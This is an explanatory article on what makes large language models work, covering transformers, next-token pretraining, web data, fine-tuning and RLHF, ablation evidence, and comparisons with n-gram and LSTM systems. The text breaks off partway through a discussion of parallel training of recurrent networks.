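# What makes large language models work: the evidence for architecture, pretraining, web data and fine-tuning

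## What is the standard account of why language models work?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots that run on such models. According to the usual explanation, the models work because engineers take a transformer, a neural network design from 2017, and train it in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. In the second, called fine-tuning, engineers train the same network a little further on a much smaller set of chosen examples and human judgements, so that it answers people instead of merely continuing their text.

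The account accurately describes how ChatGPT came about, but it is an incomplete explanation of why language models work. It lists what went into a system without showing which ingredients mattered, how much, or whether something else would have done as well.

### The ingredients

A language model works on tokens, units that are usually a word or a piece of a word. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. For the GPT models, engineers build that vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters, merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text into a new unit, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 16.2 billion words of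 web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word.

The transformer takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which every position draws information directly from other positions, and a feedforward step, which transforms each position's vector separately. In the GPT models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the model can't see the token it is being trained to predict. After the last layer, the network compares the final vector with every token in the vocabulary and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. The numbers in the lookup tables and layers are the model's parameters, which training adjusts.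 GPT-1 had 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, while GPT-3 had 96 layers and vectors of 12,288. The transformer displaced the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads text one token at a time.

The next-token objective is the rule for adjusting the parameters. In the form that Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, gave it in 2018, training looks for the parameters Θ that maximise

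L(Θ) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, and P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers usually flip the sign and divide by the number of tokens. The result is called the loss, and it is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the true next tokens.

Take the four-word context "She poured the hot", and suppose for simplicity that the model spreads all its probability over three candidates:

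| Candidate | Probability | Loss if this is the true next token |
|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.6 | −ln 0.6 = 0.51 |
| water | 0.3 | −ln 0.3 = 1.20 |
| soup | 0.1 | −ln 0.1 = 2.30 |

If the text continues with "water", the loss at this position is 1.20 nats, the unit for losses calculated with natural logarithms. The loss doesn't depend on how the model divided the remaining 0.7 between "tea" and "soup". A training step then shifts the parameters slightly so that "water" becomes more probable after this context and others like it. If its probability rose to 0.5, the loss would fall to 0.69. A model that gave all 50,257 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 10.8. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and is the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing among. GPT-1 reached a perplexity of 18.4 on its training corpus, or a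 loss of about 2.9.

Next-token prediction needs no human labelling, because the next token is already in the text. Every position in every document is a training example, so the objective suits web-scale data, meaning hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens from a crawl of much of the public web.

Even GPT-3, the model that people most associate with training on the internet, was trained on heavily selected text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They kept the documents that most resembled a set of high-quality reference texts and removed near-duplicates, which left 570 gigabytes, a little over 1 percent. This filtered crawl supplied 60 percent of the training mix, with another 22 percent from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, 16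 percent from two collections of books, and 3 percent from Wikipedia (the shares are rounded). The team did not sample the sources in proportion to their size. Over the whole run, GPT-3 went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and through less than half of the filtered crawl.

Pretraining on such data yields a base model, which only continues text. If asked a question, it may well reply with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. The next step is fine-tuning, a term whose meaning has changed over the years. Radford and colleagues used it to mean adapting the model to a single task. They added a small output layer and trained the whole network on inputs x with correct labels y to maximise Σ log P(y | x₁, …, xₘ). Each new task required another round of fine-tuning.

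The fine-tuning behind chatbots aims at general helpfulness. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into a model named InstructGPT in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer.
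3. The team let the model answer about 31,000 further prompts and used reinforcement learning to shift it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

The second and third steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Post-training is the broader term for everything developers do to turn a base model into a usable assistant. Newer recipes often include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from a program that checks whether an answer is right instead of from human preferences. Many also add a mid-training stage between pretraining and post-training, using selected data such as mathematics, code and worked reasoning.

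### From GPT-1 to ChatGPT

OpenAI assembled the recipe over four and a half years, and the main change at each step fits on a line.

- GPT-1 (June 2018) changed the architecture: others had already pretrained and fine-tuned LSTMs, and Radford and colleagues did it with a transformer, on some 7,000 unpublished books.
- GPT-2 (February 2019) changed the data and the size: OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a "direct scale-up" with over ten times the parameters, trained on 8 million web pages.
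- GPT-3 (May 2020) changed the scale again, from 1.5 billion parameters to 175 billion.
- InstructGPT (early 2022) changed the fine-tuning, from none to the three steps above.
- ChatGPT (November 2022) changed the fine-tuning data: OpenAI (2022) added conversations in which human trainers had played both the user and the assistant.

The standard account simplifies what happened. With GPT-2, OpenAI also dropped the task-specific fine-tuning that had been half of the GPT-1 method, and instead just prompted the model. GPT-3 kept the GPT-2 architecture except for a sparser pattern of attention in some layers, and Brown and colleagues tested it by putting worked examples, typically 10 to 100, in the prompt. ChatGPT also had a new base model, from the GPT-3.5 series, but the announcement gives few details about it except that its training ended in early 2022. This sequence of models therefore doesn't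 show whether ChatGPT worked as it did because of the dialogue data or the better base model.

The word "pretraining" has a similar problem, because it names a stage that combines at least four things: an architecture, an objective, a dataset and an amount of compute. A benefit credited to pretraining could come from any one of these, or from a combination that works only when all its parts are present. OpenAI raised the issue early, in its announcement of GPT-1, which lists why generative pretraining helps as an open problem. The announcement also asks how much of the benefit comes from handling broader context and how much from better knowledge of the world.

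Researchers nonetheless emphasize different factors. Radford and colleagues credit the architecture, arguing that a transformer captures longer-range structure in text than an LSTM. The GPT-1 announcement gives most weight to the training objective, attributing the model's gains in commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension "predominantly" to unsupervised learning, which here means next-token prediction on raw text. The GPT-2 announcement points to the data, which is diverse enough that a model trained simply to predict the next word sees natural demonstrations of many tasks. Ouyang and colleagues argue for fine-tuning, since bigger models do not automatically follow instructions better. Kaplan and colleagues stress scale, including compute. They found that a transformer's loss depends strongly on scale and only weakly on the network's shape, a relationship described by formulas called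 scaling laws.

All of these positions came out of one company within four years, and Alec Radford is an author of most of the documents. The positions differ in emphasis, but the people who held them were using all the components together, and none had tried to build a ChatGPT with one left out.

### Three kinds of evidence

An ablation is the most direct way to find out what an ingredient does. Researchers take a working system, remove or revert one component, keep the rest fixed, and measure how much performance drops. The GPT-1 paper reports a few ablations, along with a related experiment in which Radford and colleagues varied how many pretrained layers they copied into the model before fine-tuning it. Each extra layer helped, and copying all of them improved performance by up to 9 percent on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Ablations are limited because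 engineers have usually tuned the rest of the system to suit the part being removed. A drop in performance therefore shows that this system needs the part, but not that language models in general do.

A matched comparison avoids this problem by building the alternatives separately and giving each the same data, compute and care in tuning. InstructGPT and GPT-3 come close to this for fine-tuning, because at 175 billion parameters they have the same architecture and differ only in the additional training. Human raters preferred InstructGPT's output 85 percent of the time. Choosing what to hold equal is difficult, because two designs with the same number of parameters may need different amounts of compute, and equalising one quantity may unbalance another.

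Historical comparisons look at successive systems that people actually built. Their great merit is that they cover the largest models, which hardly anyone can afford to train twice for a controlled experiment. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of text that predates the modern internet, perplexity fell from 35.8 with GPT-2 to 20.5 with GPT-3, a big improvement. But the comparison measures the combined effect of several changes between the two models: the parameter count rose more than a hundredfold, the training text grew and changed in composition, and the attention pattern changed.

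### Compute, and a common unit

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, and a simple formula gives it to a good approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes 2, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4. The formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, which Brown and colleagues put at under 10 percent of the total for the models they considered. GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or 3.14 × 10²³ operations.

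This is 3,640 petaflop/s-days in the units OpenAI used at the time, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day. OpenAI's figure for GPT-1 was 0.96, but it estimated that from the hardware and running time, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. By these figures, compute grew nearly 4,000-fold in two years, which the usual explanation of chatbots tends to leave out.

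Because C is a product of model size and training tokens, very different models can require similar amounts of compute. RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model that learned by filling in hidden words, had 355 million parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took 49 petaflop/s-days. The 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 was over seven times larger but trained on only 300 billion tokens, which took 55. Comparing models at equal size can therefore favor a different model than comparing them at equal compute.

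Compute also provides a common scale for improvements that are otherwise measured in different units, such as points on a test, nats of loss, or the preferences of human raters. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) convert each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same benefit without the improvement. Suppose a model trained with 10²¹ operations scores 60 percent on a test, and a new technique raises its score to 70 percent with the same compute. If reaching 70 percent without the technique would take 5 × 10²¹ operations, the compute-equivalent gain is 5. The definition assumes that each model makes the best use of its compute, since otherwise the gain would include the benefit of correcting inefficient training.

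The number applies only to one test, one family of models and one scale. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning InstructGPT improved its ability to follow instructions as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in pretraining compute would have, but gave no improvement on many standard language benchmarks. The fine-tuning cost about 0.3 percent as much as pretraining. The factor of 3,900 is probably so large more because additional pretraining is a poor way to get a model to do as people ask than because fine-tuning is powerful. The estimates are also rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and often could only set a lower bound by finding a published case in which a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it.

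If a technique helps large models more than small ones, its compute-equivalent gain grows with scale, and an experiment on small models measures only the smaller gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function of compute. It combines ablations of single components with comparisons of LSTMs, older transformers and modern transformers across a range of scales.

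### Why the credit is hard to assign

Few of the papers that introduced new models make such comparisons. In *On “Scientific Debt” in NLP*, Nityasya, Wibowo and colleagues (2023) complain that a typical pretraining paper presents one new idea, often a new objective, while also using more data, a larger model and better settings than its predecessors. The paper then reports a record score, and readers credit the idea. They compare this to a trial in which patients take drug A ten times a day and drug B twice a day. If patients on drug A do better, either the drug or the dose could be the reason.

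Nityasya and colleagues use the example of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, BERT averaged 79.1, compared with 74.4 for GPT-1 and 70.3 for ELMo, an LSTM-based model that reads text once in each direction. Many people attribute BERT's lead to its two-sided objective. Nityasya and colleagues retrained all three with the same transformer and the same 3.3 billion words, fine-tuned the whole of each model, and put equal effort into tuning each one, so that essentially only the objective differed.

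| Model | Original GLUE score | Score under equal conditions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 78.0 |
| GPT-1 | 74.4 | 75.4 |
| ELMo | 70.3 | 76.8 |

In the rerun, the lead over ELMo shrank from 8.8 points to 1.2, so most of what had looked like the effect of the objective came from things that ELMo could have had too. ELMo gained 6.5 points from a transformer, more data and whole-model fine-tuning, but these were introduced together, along with a small change in how its two halves combine, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The gain may not even divide into separate contributions, if the transformer is what makes the additional data useful.

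BERT's lead over GPT-1 also depended on how long the models were trained, even though they shared a dataset and an architecture. The lead was 2.6 points after the full million steps but only 0.5 after 200,000. Nityasya and colleagues think this is because BERT learns only from the roughly 15 percent of tokens that the training procedure masks, whereas a next-token model learns from every token. This comparison of two training objectives took as much computing as training ten BERTs from scratch, and BERT, at 110 million parameters, is less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3.

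## What did earlier systems lack that ChatGPT had?

Well before 2022, engineers had built systems that had some of ChatGPT's ingredients but lacked others. In 2007 Google had a language model built from more text than GPT-3 later used, but it was a table of counts, not a neural network. In 2015 two Google researchers built a neural chatbot but trained it only on dialogue. Several groups pretrained and fine-tuned LSTMs before OpenAI did the same with a transformer. These systems can serve as natural experiments, meaning comparisons that nobody planned.

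### Web data without a neural network

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, and an n-gram model predicts by counting. It takes the last n − 1 tokens of the text, finds every place where they occur in the training data, and works out how often each possible token came next:

P(w | c) = count(c followed by w) / count(c)

Here c stands for the last n − 1 tokens and w for a candidate next token. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) works through an example with three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". With n = 2, the model uses one previous word. "I" occurs three times, twice before "am" and once before "do", so P(am | I) is 2/3 and P(do | I) is 1/3. Every other word, including "like", has zero probability after "I", even though "I like ham" is good English. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, one word with zero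 probability in a test text makes the loss infinite. After a word that never occurs in the three sentences, such as "you", the formula divides by zero and gives no prediction.

More text helps less than one might expect. Jurafsky and Martin also count word pairs in 9,332 queries to a restaurant guide. They picked eight words that go well together, such as "want", "eat" and "food", yet half of the 64 possible pairs never occur. The problem gets much worse with longer sequences. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ different five-token sequences, while two trillion tokens of text can contain at most two trillion of them. Most of these sequences are nonsense, but people constantly write sensible sentences that no one has written before. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the entire web is too small to give good counts for whole sentences.

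The usual remedy is backoff. If the training data never has the previous four tokens followed by "tea", the model drops the earliest token and checks the last three, then the last two, and so on. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, used a version that needs little computation, which they named Stupid Backoff. According to a patent application with the same title (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2008), the penalty for each step back can be a constant, and the scores don't have to add up to 1. Backoff always produces an answer, but it discards context to do so. A model that falls back from "She poured the hot" to "the hot" no longer has any information about pouring, and may well rank "dog" above "tea".

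Brants and colleagues built this model for Google's translation system, where its weaknesses mattered less. To translate a foreign sentence f, the system looked for the English sentence e that maximised P(e) × P(f | e). A separate translation model, trained on texts in both languages, supplied P(f | e). The n-gram model supplied P(e), which measured how closely e resembled ordinary English. It therefore only helped choose between candidates whose meaning came from the foreign text, and never had to compose anything itself.

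Jeff Dean, one of the engineers on Google's translation system, describes the work in Patel's interview *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*. Most models then used sequences of two or three words, while Google's used five. The research version took 12 hours to translate a sentence because it needed 100,000 disk lookups for every word. Dean spent two or three months on a compressed version that fit in the memory of 200 machines and translated a sentence in about 100 milliseconds.

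This model was larger than GPT-3 by two measures. It was trained on up to two trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as GPT-3. It also stored up to 300 billion n-grams, and Dean's Google profile page, *Jeffrey Dean*, describes the work as training 300-billion-parameter language models, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. But it was no use for conversation. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, told Patel he had never felt that n-gram models would turn into artificial intelligence. Text from an n-gram model makes sense for only a few words at a time. A three-word model of Jane Austen's novels in Jurafsky and Martin's chapter produces "with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed".

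Google's model lacked GPT-3's compute as well as its network. Counting takes a handful of operations per token, whereas training GPT-3 took about a trillion (6 × 174.6 billion). It's hard to see, though, how a table of counts could use that much compute.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed the five-word window, a possible reason earlier systems fell short. Its model finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the training text and counts what comes next. A table of all such sequences would be impossibly large, so the model uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the tokens that start there. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase side by side, so a program can look them up much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. The combined index covers five trillion tokens.

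For their main test, Liu and colleagues used 360 billion tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, after removing documents that overlapped with the test documents. They counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the true next token a probability above 0.5. The unlimited model was right 47 percent of the time, and an ordinary five-token model 29 percent. The unlimited model's accuracy rose above 75 percent when the match was at least 15 tokens long. Matches that long were unusual, however, and the median match was only six tokens long even with 360 billion tokens to search.

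The model's correct predictions were mostly completions, such as the later pieces of "hippopotamus", or "Trinity College" once the text contained "educated at Tr". It did worse at the first token of a name, where the right answer depends on a fact about the subject. Counts still contain information that neural networks miss. When Liu and colleagues averaged the model's probabilities with those of Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter transformer from Meta, and searched 1.8 trillion tokens, test perplexity fell from 4.65 to 3.95. But predicting nearly half of all tokens correctly did not make the count-based model able to write. When the combined model generated text in preliminary experiments, the counts sometimes produced completely irrelevant tokens, and the text then drifted off the subject.

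A neural network can handle new contexts because it represents words as vectors, and training tends to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar surroundings. For example, a network trained on text about hot coffee and iced tea can give "hot tea" a sensible probability even if that phrase never occurred in the text.

### A neural network trained only on dialogue

In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) built a chatbot using an LSTM that compresses the incoming message into a vector and generates the reply from it. They trained it to maximise the probability of the true reply, so the objective was next-token prediction applied to conversations.

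One version of the network, trained on 30 million tokens of chats between an IT helpdesk and its customers, reached a perplexity of 8, against 18 for an n-gram model (lower is better). Another, trained on 923 million tokens of film subtitles, reached 17, against 28 for a 5-gram model.

The helpdesk bot could be useful. It helped one user with a login problem by asking about the operating system and the error message, then giving the address of a relevant page. But it asked another user, who had already said that the computer ran Linux, whether the operating system was Windows XP or Windows 7. The subtitle bot answered correctly that a cat has four legs and can't fly, but it also said that a spider has three legs and that ten minus two is seventy-two. When asked about its job in two different ways, it said first that it was a lawyer and then that it was a doctor. Four judges compared its answers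 to 200 questions with those of CleverBot, a popular chatbot that Vinyals and Le describe as rule-based. At least three of the four preferred the subtitle bot on 97 questions and CleverBot on 60. The other 43 were ties or disagreements.

Vinyals and Le attribute the weaknesses partly to the objective, since people talk to exchange information, not to predict the next step. They also say that the model had nothing to ensure consistency or supply general knowledge. But GPT-3 acquired a great deal of general knowledge with much the same objective, so the objective can't explain the missing knowledge. The training text is a more likely explanation, because GPT-3 trained on about 325 times as many tokens, and film subtitles rarely state facts such as how many legs a spider has. The subtitle bot may have been inconsistent because it learned to predict each sentence from only the one before it.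 Such short contexts may also explain why adding an attention mechanism made no significant difference to its perplexity.

### Pretraining before the transformer

In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) pretrained LSTMs on unlabelled text and then fine-tuned them to classify documents. They pretrained some with next-token prediction and others as sequence autoencoders, which read a document into a vector and then have to reproduce the document from it. They also trained LSTMs on the same tasks from scratch, so the comparison directly tests pretraining. The table gives the percentage of test documents each version misclassified.

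| Task | No pretraining | Next-token pretraining | Autoencoder pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 13.5 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (single sentences from reviews) | 20.3 | 21.7 | 20.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups (emails by topic) | 18.0 | 15.3 | 15.6 |

(The paper's text gives 9.0 instead of 7.6 for IMDB, which would still be a clear improvement.)

Part of the benefit of pretraining had little to do with knowledge of language. When Dai and Le trained an LSTM from scratch on long documents, training was unstable and broke down if they made the model larger. After pretraining, they could change its size with hardly any effect. Starting from ready-made word vectors cut the IMDB error to 10.0% and gave more than half of the improvement that full next-token pretraining did.

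Pretraining on the task's own text didn't help on Rotten Tomatoes, which has only about 10,700 sentences. When Dai and Le also pretrained the autoencoder on 7.9 million Amazon film reviews, the error fell to 16.7%. This was an early sign that pretraining helps when it adds text that the task doesn't have, though the added text was still all about films.

Researchers soon extended the method to systems that generate text. In *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016), Ramachandran, Liu and Le noticed that the part of a translation model that produces the output is essentially a language model with an extra input. They therefore pretrained a separate LSTM on each language and copied the weights into the translation model before training it on translations. The same could have been done with Vinyals and Le's chatbot.

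Two systems from 2018 made LSTM pretraining more general. ULMFiT, by Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder, fine-tuned a single pretrained language model for many kinds of document classification and cut the error by 18 to 24 percent on most of its test sets. ELMo, by Matthew Peters and colleagues, left the pretrained network unchanged and fed its internal vectors into a separate model for each task, which reduced errors by 6 to 20 percent across six tasks, including question answering. Pretraining followed by task-specific training was therefore already working well when GPT-1 came out a few months later. OpenAI presented GPT-1 as building on Dai and Le and extending ULMFiT to a broader range of tasks.

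### The GPT-1 ablations

GPT-1 is the one early system whose developers removed the ingredients separately. Radford and colleagues tested four versions on eight language-understanding tasks, with higher scores being better:

| Task | Full model | No pretraining | LSTM instead of transformer | No auxiliary objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 45.4 | 18.9 | 30.3 | 47.9 |
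| SST-2 (is the review positive?) | 91.3 | 84.0 | 90.5 | 92.0 |
| MRPC (paraphrases in news) | 82.3 | 79.4 | 83.2 | 84.9 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 82.0 | 30.9 | 71.8 | 83.2 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 70.3 | 65.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 81.8 | 75.7 | 73.7 | 81.1 |
| QNLI (does the text answer the question?) | 88.1 | 71.2 | 81.1 | 86.9 |
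| RTE (inference, small dataset) | 56.0 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 54.4 |
| **Average** | **74.7** | **59.9** | **69.1** | **75.0** |

The auxiliary objective kept training the model on next-token prediction during fine-tuning, at half weight. It helped on QQP and the three inference tasks but hurt on the other four, and dropping it raised the average score slightly. Radford and colleagues suggest that larger datasets benefit from it but smaller ones do not.

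Removing pretraining lowered the average score by 14.8 points, while replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered it by 5.6. A pretrained LSTM also beat a transformer without pretraining on every task except MNLI. These results suggest that pretraining mattered more than architecture.

Much of the gap comes from two tasks, STS-B and CoLA. STS-B alone, which has only about 5,700 training examples, accounts for over 40 percent of the loss from removing pretraining. Without these two tasks, the average loss is 6.7 points for pretraining and 3.1 for the transformer. Pretraining still matters more, but the size of both losses depends on which tasks are included.

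The architecture comparison is also uneven, because the transformer had 12 layers and the LSTM had a single layer of 2,048 units. Some of the 5.6 points may reflect depth or size rather than the difference between attention and recurrence. A deeper LSTM might have done better, or it might have been too hard to train.

The table doesn't include an LSTM without pretraining, the one missing result needed to tell whether the transformer and pretraining help each other. If their effects were independent, that LSTM would have averaged about 54.3, which is the pretrained LSTM's 69.1 minus the 14.8 points that pretraining added to the transformer. A higher score would have meant that pretraining helps the transformer more than the LSTM, and a lower score would have meant the reverse. Dai and Le trained LSTMs with and without pretraining, but on other tasks and with no transformer for comparison.

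Results on film reviews show how much the contributions of pretraining and fine-tuning can overlap. OpenAI tested the pretrained transformer without fine-tuning by adding the word "very" to the end of a sentence and checking whether "positive" or "negative" was the more probable next word. This was right about 80 percent of the time. The transformer scored 84.0 percent with fine-tuning alone and 91.3 percent with both. Guessing would score 50 percent, so pretraining alone added about 30 points and fine-tuning alone added 34, but the two together added only 41. Each therefore added much less when the other was already present, with pretraining adding about 7 points and fine-tuning about 11.

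The ablations don't test the effect of web data, because every pretrained version learned from the same 7,000 or so books, about 5 gigabytes of text. They do provide weak evidence that the kind of text matters. Radford and colleagues list scores on five tasks for both their pretrained LSTM and a single-task system with ELMo, and the LSTM did better on all but CoLA. ELMo was pretrained on about as much text, but the sentences were shuffled, so it had no long passages to learn from. However, the two systems also used their pretrained networks differently, which could equally explain the result.

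### Transformers for conversation, and the problem of size

Google had built large transformers for dialogue before ChatGPT came out. Meena, from 2020, had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion words of social media conversations. Google had people judge whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79 percent, compared with 86 percent for humans and 56 percent for the best of the older chatbots in the test. Like Vinyals and Le's 2015 bot, Meena learned from dialogue alone, which suggests that a better network and far more data can fix much of what was wrong with the earlier bot.

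LaMDA, which Google announced in 2021, had up to 137 billion parameters and was pretrained on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text. Google then fine-tuned it with ratings from paid workers, and used the ratings it predicted for possible replies to choose between them. LaMDA had every ingredient in the standard account, so it isn't evidence of what happens when one is missing. Its differences from ChatGPT were subtler. For example, it wasn't trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Google let only a limited number of people use it.

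The older systems show that no single ingredient was enough. Google had trillions of tokens of web text in 2007, Vinyals and Le trained a neural network on conversations, and Dai and Le pretrained a model and then fine-tuned it. None of these systems came close to a general assistant. GPT-1 combined a transformer with pretraining and fine-tuning, but it still had to be fine-tuned separately for each task.

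The failures of earlier systems don't show that every ingredient was necessary, because those systems also used much less compute. GPT-1 itself took only a month to train on eight graphics processors. In 1990 Dean wrote an undergraduate thesis on training neural networks on 32 processors at once, believing this would be enough for impressive results. Dean told Patel that it took about a million times more compute before neural networks began to work on real problems. Anyone judging from the experiments of 1990 could easily have concluded that the method was wrong. It may be the same mistake to dismiss LSTMs because of their results from 2015 to 2018, since nobody had trained one with the data and compute of GPT-3.

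## How much better is the transformer than the recurrent network it replaced?

The transformer is clearly better than a plain LSTM at equal compute, and its lead seems to grow with scale. In the most careful experiment so far, small LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as transformers to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. But redesigned LSTMs have recently matched or beaten transformers at up to 7 billion parameters, so recurrence itself probably didn't cause the plain LSTM's disadvantage.

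Comparing the early pretrained systems can't settle the question, because they differed in more than architecture. *On the comparability of pre-trained language models* (2020) lists ULMFiT, an LSTM, at 33 million parameters and 0.18 gigabytes of training text. GPT-1, a transformer, had 117 million parameters and several gigabytes of text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) statistically attributes 79 percent of the improvement from a 2016 LSTM to a 2018 transformer to having more parameters, and only about 21 percent to more efficient methods. Replacing the transformer in GPT-1 with an LSTM lowered its score by 5.6 points, but even this ablation compared the two architectures at only one size.

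### How an LSTM reads a sentence

An LSTM keeps a running summary of the text in two vectors, a cell state c and an output h, which together make up its recurrent state. Both start at zero, and the network updates them at every token. Here is a common version of the update, close to the one that Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, start from, with a few minor terms left out:

1. fₜ = σ(A₁hₜ₋₁ + B₁xₜ) gives the forget gate, which sets how much of the old cell state to keep.
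2. zₜ = tanh(A₂hₜ₋₁ + B₂xₜ) gives the new content.
3. cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ) ⊙ zₜ mixes the old state with the new content.
4. oₜ = σ(A₃hₜ₋₁ + B₃xₜ) gives the output gate.
5. hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) gives the output, which the network uses to predict the next token.

The vector xₜ represents the current token, and training adjusts the matrices A and B. The function σ maps each number to between 0 and 1, tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number.

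This example follows one number in the cell state as the network processes the three tokens "She poured hot". We assume the number is high when the text is about pouring a liquid. The values are invented and rounded.

| Token | Old c | Forget gate f | New content z | New c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| poured | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| hot | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.72 |

After "hot", the state still contains most of the signal from "poured", which makes "tea" a more likely next token than "dog". But the signal fades over longer text. With a forget gate of 0.99 and no new content, 37 percent of it would remain after 100 tokens and 0.004 percent after 1,000. Training can push a gate closer to 1, but that part of the state then takes in very little new information. The state also doesn't grow with the text, so the network has to fit everything it may need later into a fixed set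 of numbers.

### How attention works

A transformer keeps a separate vector for every token instead of a single summary. In each attention step, it multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much information passes between them, and the value is the information that passes. For a token with query q, the output is

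Attention(q, K, V) = softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of K and V are the keys and values of the token and all earlier tokens. The product qKᵀ gives one score for each of these tokens. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key vector, stops the scores from becoming too large when d is large. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results are positive and add up to 1. The output is the average of the values, weighted by these results.

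Suppose the query for "hot" is (2, 0, 2, 0), so d is 4:

| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |
| poured | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 1) |
| hot | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 0.5) |

The weighted average of the values is (0.09, 0.79). If the first number stands for people and the second for liquids, the vector for "hot" now contains a strong signal that a liquid is involved, most of it from "poured". A real layer repeats this calculation several times in parallel with different matrices, so that one set of weights can give most weight to the verb and another to the subject.

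### Direct access and parallel training

Attention has two advantages over an LSTM. The first is direct access to distant tokens. If a thousand tokens came between "poured" and "hot", attention would still compare their query and key directly, although the extra tokens could reduce the weight "poured" and "hot" give each other. An LSTM would have to preserve the same information through a thousand updates. Direct access takes a lot of memory and computation, because the model must store a key and a value for every token and compare each token with itself and all the earlier ones. For 1,024 tokens this makes 524,800 pairs, and a text ten times as long has about a hundred times as many. An LSTM does the same amount of computation for each token however long the text is.

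The transformer's other advantage is that it trains faster. The whole training text is known in advance, so a transformer can calculate the queries, keys and values for all positions at once and get all the scores from one large matrix multiplication, which graphics processors are very good at. An LSTM can't calculate its third state until it has the second, so 1,024 tokens take 1,024 consecutive steps. Each step also uses the chip inefficiently. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chip splits a multiplication among many processors, but the next step needs the results from all of them, so the chip has to keep writing the state to slower memory and loading it again. The transformer loses this advantage when it generates text, because both architectures then produce one token at a time.

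Recurrence alone doesn't prevent parallel training. Suppose each update only multiplied the old state by a number a and added a number b. Two updates in a row would then be equivalent to a single update of the same kind:

a₂(a₁c + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)c + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

A chip could merge all neighbouring pairs of updates at the same time, then keep merging the results in pairs, and so process 1,024 tokens in 10 rounds. This doesn't work for an LSTM because its gates depend on the previous output through σ and tanh, so two updates don't combine into one simple formula.

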